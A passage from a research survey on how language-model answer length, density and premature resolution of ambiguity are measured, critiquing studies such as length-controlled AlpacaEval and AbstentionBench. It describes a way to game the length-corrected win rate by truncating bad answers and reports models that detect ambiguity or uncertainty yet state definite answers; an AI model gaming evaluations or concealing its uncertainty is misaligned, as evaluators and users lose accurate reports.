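*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this win rate is easy to manipulate by changing the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% against itself. Telling it to answer with as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information lowered it to 22.9%.

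Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. It starts with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a sum of terms into a probability:

P(win) = logistic(M + I + φ · tanh(d / s))

M is the overall difference in quality between the model and the baseline. The term I adjusts for the instruction, since a model may do relatively well on easy requests and badly on hard ones. In the remaining term, which accounts for length, d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50%.

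The researchers fit this formula to the judge's verdicts to estimate M, I and φ. They then set d to 0, as if the answers were the same length. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions.

Suppose that M and I add up to −0.4 for some instruction, that φ is 1, and that s is 500 characters. The model writes 2,000 characters and the baseline 1,500, so d is 500, d / s is 1, and tanh(1) is about 0.76. The total is 0.36, which gives the model a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model looked better than the baseline only because it wrote more. Another 500 characters would have raised its chance from 59% to only 64%.

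With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when the researchers asked it for concise or detailed answers. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. An older version of GPT-4 with short answers climbed 20 places, while several open models with very long answers dropped eight.

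The correction creates a new way to cheat, because a developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters so that the regression attributes their losses to their short length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this, the answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

### Are longer answers winning because they contain more?

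Hu and colleagues object that length is only a surface feature. They argue that an answer's quality depends on its "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and its "information mass", the amount of information it contains. In their account, longer answers usually win comparisons because they contain more information.

Their experiments give this some support. When they pasted the same answer three times in a row, which added length but no information, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, while detailed answers that stayed on topic won, so the judge was evidently not choosing on length alone.

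But readers don't always need more information. In an example from Hu and colleagues' own paper, a model asked whether a tweet was offensive wrote more than 575 words of analysis. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter one, but people preferred the short one. A judge that rewards information whether or not the reader needs it will reward over-explanation.

The objection does expose a limit of the length-controlled win rate. Its regression has no term for information, so the length term captures the effect of useful detail as well as padding. Hu and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. In their study, people preferred GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers to the baseline's ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%.

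That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the length-controlled rate is meant to estimate what would happen if both answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues tested that case too, by matching each answer with a baseline answer of similar length:

| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | People, ordinary baseline | People, baseline of similar length | Length-controlled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
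| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

In all three rows, the length-controlled rate is closer to the people's choices in the matched comparison than in the ordinary one. It still differs from them by more than nine points in the last row, where it may be removing credit for useful content.

Preference training raised Tülu 2's win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points in the ordinary comparison and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against baseline answers of similar length. Most of the gain remained when lengths were matched, so the training seems to have improved the answers as well as lengthening them.

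Even a perfect length correction would not measure whether an answer was the right length, because it removes the reward for writing too much without adding a penalty. A model that answered "Who wrote 1984?" with a good essay could still score well.

### Do models pad when they are unsure?

People who don't know an answer often use more words than they need. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, looked for the same pattern in models and called it verbosity compensation. They define it as responding to a request for a concise answer with one that could be shorter without losing information.

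Researchers tested 14 models on five sets of questions. Four sets required finding a fact in a long text, such as a research paper or a whole book, and the fifth covered academic subjects. Every reference answer had at most three words, and the researchers prompted the models to use a single phrase if possible. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose.

All 14 models gave verbose answers on all five sets. Llama 3 70B did so least often, in 13.6% of cases on average. GPT-4o averaged 29%, with a high of 50.4% on questions about books and film scripts. Some verbose answers were vague. One model was asked for the size of a dataset and wrote "It is very large" when the answer was 3,029. Others listed several possibilities. One model answered a question about bunny costumes with "Pig, donkey, rabbit", a list that included the correct animal. The rest repeated the question, added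 details or used unnecessary formatting.

The verbose answers were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Averaged over all models and datasets, recall was 12 percentage points lower for verbose answers than for concise ones. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers. Recall tends to favour longer answers, because they have more chances to include the right word, so the true gap may be larger. One exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verbose answers on the books and film scripts had recall 9.4 points higher than its concise ones.

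To test the link between answer length and uncertainty, the researchers estimated the uncertainty of four models' answers. For the open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words it writes. Uncertainty rose with length in all four models, most sharply at around three tokens.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty can lengthen an answer by changing its first token. When a model is confident, an informative token, such as the first digit of a number, has a clearly higher probability than the others. When it is unsure, the probabilities are more even, and the model may start with a safe token, such as a word from the question. A sentence usually can't end there, so the answer gets longer.

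The proposed fix is a cascade. A weak model answers first, and if its answer is verbose, a stronger model answers instead. On the questions about research papers, Mistral 7B was verbose 63.8% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%, while a cascade of the two was verbose 16.6% of the time. The cascade is verbose less often than either model alone because it returns a verbose answer only when both models produce one, but it doesn't make either model less prone to padding.

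The study shows that padding and errors are correlated, but a hard question could cause both. Shortening a wrong answer wouldn't supply the missing information, just as cutting "It is very large" to "Large" wouldn't produce the figure 3,029. The finding may be most useful for detecting errors, since an unexpectedly wordy reply to a request for one phrase is a reason to check the answer.

YapBench found excess length on easy factual and coding questions. Uncertainty can't explain this, and length bias in training is a better explanation. Uncertainty is a more plausible cause on hard questions, and perhaps on prompts like "42", where it's unclear what the user wants.

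### Are longer answers more accurate?

There is little sign that longer visible answers are generally more accurate, so accuracy probably doesn't justify the excess. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions and found no meaningful association between a response's length and its correctness.

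One experiment seems to show that brevity improves accuracy. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then asked seven of the models for brief answers, with limits such as 50 words for a mathematics problem. The large models' median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

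The 26-point increase is large but hard to interpret, because Hakim selected problems that the large models had done badly on. Some of those failures were probably flukes of a particular prompt, in which case almost any new prompt would have improved the results. Hakim could have tested this by rewording the prompt without adding a length limit, or by running the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems. Hakim's claim that brevity put the large models ahead in mathematics and science rests on just 24 problems.

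Brevity didn't always help, even on the selected problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the large models fell slightly further behind the small ones. When the prompt allowed only the final answer, accuracy declined for both large and small models. This fits Feiglin and colleagues' earlier finding that a reminder to be concise sharply reduced the share of full answers from some models.

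A strict length limit can make answers worse because many models have no separate place to reason and must work through the problem in the answer itself. A 50-word limit leaves room for a few steps of arithmetic, and an answer-only prompt leaves none.

Models that reason before they answer don't have this problem, but the length of their reasoning needs a separate assessment. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic mathematics in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* Reasoning models generated about 18 times as many tokens as the others and were sometimes less accurate. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high didn't improve the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models, but restricting the number of tokens reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. Much of the reasoning may have been unnecessary, but cutting it short can still stop a model before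 it reaches the answer.

Wordier reasoning typically raises accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points over shorter reasoning that contains the same facts, operations and intermediate results. Filler of the same length doesn't have this effect, and the benefit depends on how well the longer version is written. Extra reasoning seems to help most when it includes checking. These gains don't justify long answers, since a model can check its work at length and then give the user one sentence.

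### What developers do about length

OpenAI has separate settings for answer length and reasoning effort. When Zarei and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge, they set its reasoning effort to "minimal" and its verbosity to "low". A programmer can ask for a short answer without also asking for less reasoning. Chatbot users usually get the default, which OpenAI's Model Spec now leaves largely to the model.

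Users can also ask for a particular length, but models are often bad at keeping to one. In the study of *Guardian* summaries, GPT-OSS-120B's first drafts came within 10% of the requested word count 60% of the time, while GLM-4.5-Air's did so only 7% of the time. Zarei and colleagues solved this by using an ordinary word counter to check each draft, telling the model how far off it was, and asking for another, up to 100 times if necessary. All but 4 of the 800 summaries ended up within the limit.

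## How is over-compression measured, and what does dense text cost the reader?

A word count measures a summary's length, not how hard it is to read. Reading time is the number of words multiplied by the average time per word, so halving the words saves no time if each remaining word takes twice as long to read. Readers may also have to go back to work out how two statements are connected.

Some people ask models for dense text. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) quotes popular advice for cutting the cost of running a model: "Talk short. Drop grammar. Save token". Models can also write densely without being asked. A post on slhck.info (2026) describes Claude's prose at its worst as "highly compressed half-sentences, with nouns as adjectives".

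### What the measures count

The simplest measures are average word length and how common the words are in the language. Long or rare words usually take longer to read.

Surprisal is a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Readers tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal. A rare word can have low surprisal, as "sulphide" does after "iron". Perplexity converts average surprisal into a number of equally likely words, so an average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 2³, or 8.

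Lexical diversity is how varied a text's vocabulary is. One measure, MTLD, divides a text into stretches, ending each when the number of different words, as a share of all words in the stretch, falls below 0.72. The score is the average number of words per stretch, so repetitive text scores low.

A text's compressibility is how small a file it can be stored in. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, stores a word with probability P in about −log₂ P bits, a quantity called the word's surprisal. Dense text has few predictable words, so it compresses poorly for its length. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that gzip, a common compression program, shrinks most text to about 33% of its size, while coding with a language model's probabilities shrinks Wikipedia text to about 10%.

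Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers succinctly before compressing them. The resulting files were about 3% of the size of the original answers, roughly half the size achieved by compression alone. This figure doesn't measure density alone, because a rewrite can save space by dropping content as well as by packing it more tightly. Comparing the file size with the length of the rewrite, instead of the original, would measure density better. The researchers checked the quality of the rewrites using mathematics and programming problems, but didn't test them with readers.

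### One passage in two forms

Here is some cooking advice in ordinary prose:

> Eggs keep cooking after you take them off the heat, so it helps to cool them in iced water. If an egg gets too hot, iron in the yolk reacts with sulphur in the white and leaves a green ring around the yolk. The egg is still safe to eat.

And in telegraphic form:

> Ice-bath eggs: carryover cooking. Overheating gives FeS yolk ring. Safe.

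A cook who doesn't know the term "carryover cooking" can't tell whether it is the reason for the ice bath or something the ice bath does. The passage doesn't explain that "FeS" is the chemical formula for iron sulphide. "Safe" could describe the ring, the eggs or the method.

| Measure | Ordinary | Telegraphic |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 49 | 10 |
| Letters per word | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 82% | 100% |
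| Content words per function word | 0.96 | impossible to calculate |

The last measure comes from *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), which counts nouns, verbs and adjectives as content words and everything else as function words. The measure is the most direct test for missing connectives such as "because" and "but", though it gives them no more weight than "the". The telegraphic version has no function words, so the calculation would divide by zero. The paper's procedure records such a text as missing data, so the measure fails on the most extreme cases.

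Removing connectives also raises letters per word and lexical diversity, but only because function words are short and often repeated. It usually raises surprisal too, since "because" leads the reader to expect a reason, while nothing prepares the reader for "carryover". None of these measures can show that the first sentence has two possible meanings.

Undefined terms need a different test. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) measures jargon as the share of words missing from the Dale-Chall list of 3,000 familiar English words. That should catch "carryover" and "FeS", but it would count "FeS" whether or not the passage defined it. Changing it to "FeS (iron sulphide)" would help the reader but add another unfamiliar word to the count. Surprisal can miss terms the reader doesn't know, because a model trained on chemistry textbooks may assign "FeS" a fairly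 high probability even if the reader is a cook who has never seen it.

Another approach is to have a model judge whether the short and full versions of an answer imply each other. Adeyemi and colleagues told models to answer test questions without articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words. Accuracy mostly held up, but for six of the eight models, 51.9% of the answers were correct but failed this check against the same model's full answer. The full answers included step-by-step reasoning, so a short answer could fail by omitting steps the reader didn't need.

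Grammatical features are more specific signs of density. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* counts features such as stacks of three or more nouns (e.g. "FeS yolk ring") and clauses that omit an optional "that". The paper also trains a small model to turn event descriptions into sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a constraint to keep it close to its original style, the model dropped "that" more than 98% of the time under even the smallest penalty, and it also began dropping the word in phrases it had not been trained on. People, by contrast, are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

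This experiment shows that pressure for brevity can remove words that help readers, but it doesn't show that such pressure explains the style of commercial models. The trend is also reversible, since Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

### Predicting how long people would read

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, estimated whether readers would spend more time on a model's prose than on a person's. They trained a predictor on eye-tracking recordings, which show how long a reader's gaze rests on each word. Most of the readers came from a group of 360 native English speakers who read *Guardian* articles. Others read an Agatha Christie novel or short encyclopedia entries. The predictor learned to estimate the average time readers spent on each word.

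The researchers then asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite each of 500 news articles by 50 journalists in its own words, keeping the same facts and leaving out nothing of substance. The model refused four, which left 496 pairs of originals and rewrites.

| Average | Human articles | Model rewrites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
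| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Word frequency | 0.0073 | 0.0067 | −7.6% |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | 103 | 135 | +31.8% |
| Surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |

The rewrites were shorter, but each word took slightly longer to read, which cancelled more than half of the time saved. The rewrites that shortened their originals most tended to have the largest increases in time per word, with a correlation of −0.458. Increases in word length correlated most strongly with extra time per word (0.588). The model chose rarer words but put them where they were easy to predict, so surprisal fell, which probably kept the predicted time from rising further.

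### How much weight can 3.5 milliseconds bear?

Cekini and colleagues predicted these times rather than recording people reading the 496 pairs. When they tested the predictor on texts with recorded reading times, its estimate of a text's average time per word was off by 15.00 ms on new *Guardian* articles and by 16.09 ms on a separate collection of short passages. Both errors are more than four times the 3.5 ms difference between the human articles and the rewrites.

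The difference could still be meaningful, because random errors largely cancel over 496 pairs and the statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation. A consistent error in one direction is a greater risk. The predictor was trained on human prose, and if it overestimates reading time for a model's prose by just 1.5%, the whole difference disappears. Its prediction of 230 ms per word for the news articles was also outside the range of its tests, where readers averaged 193 and 200 ms.

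Even if the predictions are right, the differences are only 1 to 2 percent. A reader would save a second and a half on an article that takes almost two minutes.

The correlation of −0.458 could arise because cutting short, easy words raises the average reading time per word, even if the reader isn't working harder. If a sentence has five short words that take 150 ms each and five long ones that take 300 ms each, the average is 225 ms. Removing two of the short words raises the average to about 244 ms, although each remaining word takes as long as before and the whole sentence takes less time.

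The rewrites were also a mild test of over-compression, because they were only 3% shorter and the instructions required the model to keep everything of substance. The study is therefore mostly about ordinary model prose. It also didn't measure comprehension, and someone can read "FeS yolk ring" in under a second without understanding it. Cekini and colleagues say that studies with human readers are needed to show whether the differences affect effort or comprehension.

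### Text that models can read and people can't

A common way to check a shortened text is to see whether a model can still answer questions from it. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, show why this is a poor test of readability. They asked models to compress documents for another model, using any language or symbol, without regard for human readers. In one compressed legal judgment, π stands for the home buyer, a small picture of a house stands for the property, and the verdict is in Chinese. In their most striking result, a model kept 99.5% of its accuracy when answering questions from a text cut to 27.9% of its original length.

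The text measures detected the over-compression. On ten long passages, the share of words that the Dale-Chall formula treats as difficult rose from 36% to 80%. Perplexity measured with Llama 3 8B rose from 9.6 to 176.6, compared with only 11.3 for an ordinary summary.

Zhu and colleagues then gave university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro three multiple-choice questions on each passage. The students answered less accurately and found the text harder when it was compressed, while Gemini's accuracy remained high. Gemini had written the compressed versions, which may have helped it answer. In a larger test, GPT-5.4 answered 94.4% of questions correctly from the original texts but 83.2% from versions compressed by Gemini, so even models can lose information in a text that another model wrote.

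Thirty questions are too few to estimate the size of the students' loss, but they do show that a model can recover information from text that isn't readable to people. ConCISE uses a model to check whether a shortened answer keeps its meaning, so an answer may pass even if a reader can't extract the information from it.

### What happens when people read dense answers?

Very few studies have given people terse or jargon-heavy model answers and tested what they understood. Zhu's study with students comes closest, but it used Greek letters and pictures, which chatbots don't normally answer in. Other studies have recorded what people prefer, or how they react during a conversation.

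In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) gave readers from other sciences dense summaries of computer science papers. The readers most often marked stacked nouns, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms as difficult. In 73 of 92 comparisons, they found a version simplified by GPT-4o-mini easier to understand than the original. The test is indirect because experts wrote the dense summaries and the readers judged their own understanding.

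Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly researchers, a slider that changed the complexity of a chatbot's explanations of unfamiliar science. When they lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. A model that shortens its answers by using technical terms would meet the wish for a shorter answer but add jargon. The study had no comprehension test, so it can't show whether the simpler answers taught people more.

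The largest body of evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who searched more than 84,000 real ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money or health for messages showing confusion, such as "I don't get your answer". Density, measured as content words per function word, had no clear link with confusion on its own. In the conversations about money, however, longer answers went with less confusion when density was low and more confusion when it was high.

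That pattern fits the idea that readers can cope with an answer that is long or dense more easily than one that is both, but it did not appear in the conversations about health. Another possible explanation is that difficult questions produce long, dense answers and also confuse people for other reasons. Wang and colleagues adjusted for topic and the user's aim, but this only partly solves the problem. Their measure also misses anyone who misunderstood an answer without realising it, or gave up and left.

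## How is premature resolution of ambiguity measured?

To detect when a model has settled too early on one meaning of a question, researchers need questions they know have several readings and a rule for which replies handle those readings acceptably. They disagree about the rule, so the same reply can pass one test and fail another. Measures of length and density can't detect the fault. If a user asks how long to boil an egg, for example, "Ten minutes" is short, easy to read and correct for a hard-boiled egg, but the user may want a soft-boiled one.

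### Six kinds of ambiguity

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous questions into six main kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the user hasn't specified |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The film of 1982, 1999 or 2014 |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | Whether to name a continent, a front or a battle |
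| Wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | Whether they want a translation or the flower that serves as the symbol |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The country |

A question can be ambiguous in more than one way. "Who was the president?" lacks a country as well as a year.

### Which replies count as success?

A model can respond acceptably to "Who played Annie?" by asking which film the user means, naming the actress in each film, or giving one name and stating the assumption behind it. It resolves the ambiguity prematurely if it gives one name and nothing else.

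Each acceptable reply has a drawback. Asking a clarifying question delays the answer. Stating an assumption takes only a few words, but a user who meant something else has to notice it and write again. Answering every reading makes the reply longer, and the model has to answer each one correctly. Su and Cardie gave GPT-4.1 a separate, specific question for each reading of an ambiguous question, and it answered the whole set correctly for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions.

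*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and includes questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't stated the dog's weight. A model passes if it asks for clarification, answers each reading of the question or points out the ambiguity, and fails if it gives a single answer with no disclaimer.

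Su and Cardie's main measure is narrower, since it counts only explicit questions to the user. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, take a third approach and check whether the model's answer matches what a particular user meant. Here is how the three tests would treat four replies about Annie:

| Reply | Su and Cardie | AbstentionBench | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
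| "Which film do you mean?" | clarifying question | pass | useful question |
| "Aileen Quinn in 1982, Alicia Morton in 1999 and Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014." | plain answer | pass | three guesses |
| "Assuming you mean the 2014 film, Quvenzhané Wallis." | plain answer | probably a pass | one guess |
| "Quvenzhané Wallis." | plain answer | fail | one guess |

AbstentionBench comes closest to measuring premature resolution because it is the only one of the three tests that separates the last reply from the two above it. The other two measure how often models ask for clarification and how often they guess wrong.

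AbstentionBench's main score is recall, which is how often a model gives one of these cautious replies when a question needs one. A model that replied cautiously to every question would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measure precision, the share of cautious replies that were needed. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges the replies, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions include the correct label for each question, which could make it more likely to accept a doubtful reply.

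The benchmark also leaves out a set of questions whose answers depend on the date. Kirichenko and colleagues reason that these have several answers, so a model should be able to give one. Su and Cardie would classify many of them as ambiguous.

### Do models notice ambiguity and keep quiet about it?

A model might answer only one reading of an ambiguous question because it failed to detect the others, or because it detected them and answered anyway. To separate these explanations, Su and Cardie used AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset built from real search queries. Its creators marked which questions were ambiguous and rewrote each of those as several specific questions. Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and had ten models answer them in one test and classify them as ambiguous or unambiguous in another.

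These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Called an ambiguous question ambiguous | Called a clear question ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a clear question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

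Most of the ten models recognised most of the ambiguous questions, yet none asked a clarifying question more than 4.9% of the time. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". They suggest that training rewards direct answers, though their experiment doesn't test that.

The evidence that the models can recognize ambiguity is weaker than it sounds, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o did so for 61.9% of clear questions, only 18 percentage points below its rate for ambiguous ones. A model that acted on these judgements would often ask people to clarify questions that were already clear. The instructions probably encouraged this by defining an ambiguous question as one that, among other things, "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which fits almost any question. Claude Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly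 more often when the original question was clear.

Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer for most models. Haiku's rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous inputs fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, although the passages couldn't show what the user had in mind. The models' explanations of why a question was ambiguous also differed from people's. They attributed ambiguity to shared names too often and missed differences of scope, such as between a whole war and a single battle.

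The behavioural figures rely on another model, GPT-5 nano, to label the replies, and its labels are not fully consistent. For GPT-4.1, it found an answer in 99.5% of replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. At least 99.2% should therefore have been labelled plain answers, but only 91.7% were. With an error of this size, GPT-5 nano could have missed a few clarifying questions, though hardly enough to make asking common. The study also can't show how many of the plain answers stated an assumption.

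All the models in this test are old, with GPT models dating from 2023 to early 2025 and Claude models no newer than version 4.5. AbstentionBench tested models of a similar age and found another gap between what a model works out and what it includes in its answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning had recall 24% lower, on average, than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but their final answers were definite.

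### A simulated user with something specific in mind

Counting clarifying questions doesn't show whether they were good. Dutta and colleagues therefore have the model talk with a simulated user, who has one reading of its question in mind but hasn't explained it. They give this user a list of the details needed to identify that reading. For "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", the list might be "the Brazilian Ronaldo" and "at World Cups". The user has no preference about anything else.

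GPT-5 plays the user but can reveal only what is on the list. If the model asks about a listed detail, the user supplies it. If the model asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgement. If the model answers but has assumed some details wrongly, the user corrects those details. The conversation ends when an answer fits the whole list, or after ten turns.

The researchers count three kinds of error. The first formula covers incorrect assumptions:

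Incorrect assumptions = Σ A(t, p) · [Q(t, p) = 0]

A(t, p) is 1 if the user reveals detail p on turn t, and Q(t, p) is 1 if the model asks about p on that turn. Both are 0 otherwise. The expression in square brackets equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The sum over all turns and all listed details is the number of times the user had to supply a detail that the model hadn't asked about.

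Repeated questions = Σ Q(t, p) · [p came up before turn t]

A detail has come up if the model has already asked about it or the user has already revealed it. This sum includes details that aren't on the list, so asking the same pointless question twice also counts toward it.

Irrelevant questions = Σ N(t) / I^(1 − r(t)/n)

N(t) is the number of questions on turn t about details that aren't on the list. I is the number of sensible readings of the original question, n is the number of details on the list, and r(t) is how many of those details the user has revealed or the model has got right. The penalty for an irrelevant question is 1/I at the start, when the model has little information about what the user wants, and rises to 1 once every detail is settled.

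Suppose the user could mean either the Brazilian or the Portuguese Ronaldo, and either his World Cup goals or his career goals. That makes four possible readings (I = 4) and two details to settle (n = 2). A model might first ask whether to count goals from penalty kicks, which is irrelevant and carries a penalty of 1/4. On the second turn it asks which Ronaldo the user means, and the user says the Brazilian. This question carries no penalty. On the third turn it asks whether the user wants a year-by-year breakdown, which is also irrelevant. Because one of the two details is now settled, the penalty is 1/4^(1/2), or 1/2.

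On the fourth turn, the model asks the user to confirm that they mean the Brazilian, which counts as a repeated question. On the fifth, it gives his career total, and the user has to explain that they meant World Cups, which counts as an incorrect assumption. On the sixth, it correctly answers 15. The final scores are one incorrect assumption, one repeated question and 0.75 for irrelevant questions.

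A model that immediately gave the Portuguese player's career total would make two incorrect assumptions but could reach the right answer on its second turn. A model that began by asking about the player and the competition together could also answer correctly on its second turn, and it would make no errors. Dutta and colleagues call an error-free conversation like this one "clean".

### What happened when GPT-5.4 asked more

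The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA with several sets of instructions. The figures for errors and turns are averages per conversation:

| Instructions | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| Always ask | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Optimised prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

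Without guidance, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models usually answered immediately. The behavior that Su and Cardie found therefore persisted in models released in 2026.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask about every ambiguity cut incorrect assumptions by about two thirds, but it made conversations more than twice as long, adding about four turns for each incorrect assumption avoided. Accuracy also fell, from 63.5% to 59.8%. Many of the model's questions were poor. In one recurring pattern, a user explained which sense of "why" they meant, and the model kept dividing that sense into finer ones.

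The researchers wrote the optimised prompt by having an AI coding tool review 600 conversations and turn the recurring mistakes into rules. Under these rules, the model should ask only when the ambiguity is genuine, put all its questions in one message, treat the user's reply as final, and avoid assuming the most famous reading. Conversations with this prompt took about one and a half extra turns for each incorrect assumption avoided. Having the model first consider whether a question was necessary didn't raise the share of clean conversations on AmbigQA, and neither did having it compare several simulated readings.

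The test's design largely explains why even 39.5% looks low. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, and gave every reading equal weight. A model that always guesses can match only about one reading per question, so it can reach only roughly 31% clean conversations, however sensible its guesses are. GPT-5.4 without guidance was already at that limit. Real users presumably mean the common reading more often than the rare ones, so guessing should work better in practice than in this test.

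Every question in the test is ambiguous, and both the "always ask" and the optimised prompts tell the model so. The scores therefore don't show how often the model would bother people who had asked something clear with unneeded clarifying questions. The AmbigQA instructions also tell models to state their assumptions, so the model may have openly stated an assumption that is scored as an "incorrect assumption", which wouldn't be premature resolution.

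How much a model should ask also depends on the task. For requests to chart a table of data, the instruction to always ask raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. A table limits what a model can sensibly ask about, and GPT-5.4 repeated itself much less on this task.

### Answering before the details arrive

In other conversations, the user's first message is merely incomplete, and the details follow later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) creates such conversations by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of these instructions is a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds one fact per turn.

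If a problem says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and mentions only at the end that eight melt every hour, a model that answers before reading about the melting will say three hours. Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours.

The researchers prepared 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summarisation. They gave each one to 15 models in three forms: the original instruction, the instruction split into pieces but sent in one message, and the pieces sent one per turn by a simulated user. Each model attempted each version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower with one piece per turn than with the original instruction. When all the pieces came in one message, scores were 95% of the original level, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

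Models scored lower when they first attempted an answer early in a conversation. Laban and Hayashi could study this only for programming and mathematics, because in the other four tasks the models nearly always tried to answer on the first turn. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when the first attempt came late.

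This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control when a model answered. Some problems may both lead models to answer early and be harder to solve. Another of their experiments gives better evidence that earlier turns lower scores. The simulated user revealed the pieces one by one, then repeated all of them in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the final reminder and 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a single message from the start. The model had the same information with the reminder as with the single message, so something in the earlier conversation lowered its score. Its own wrong attempts are a likely cause.

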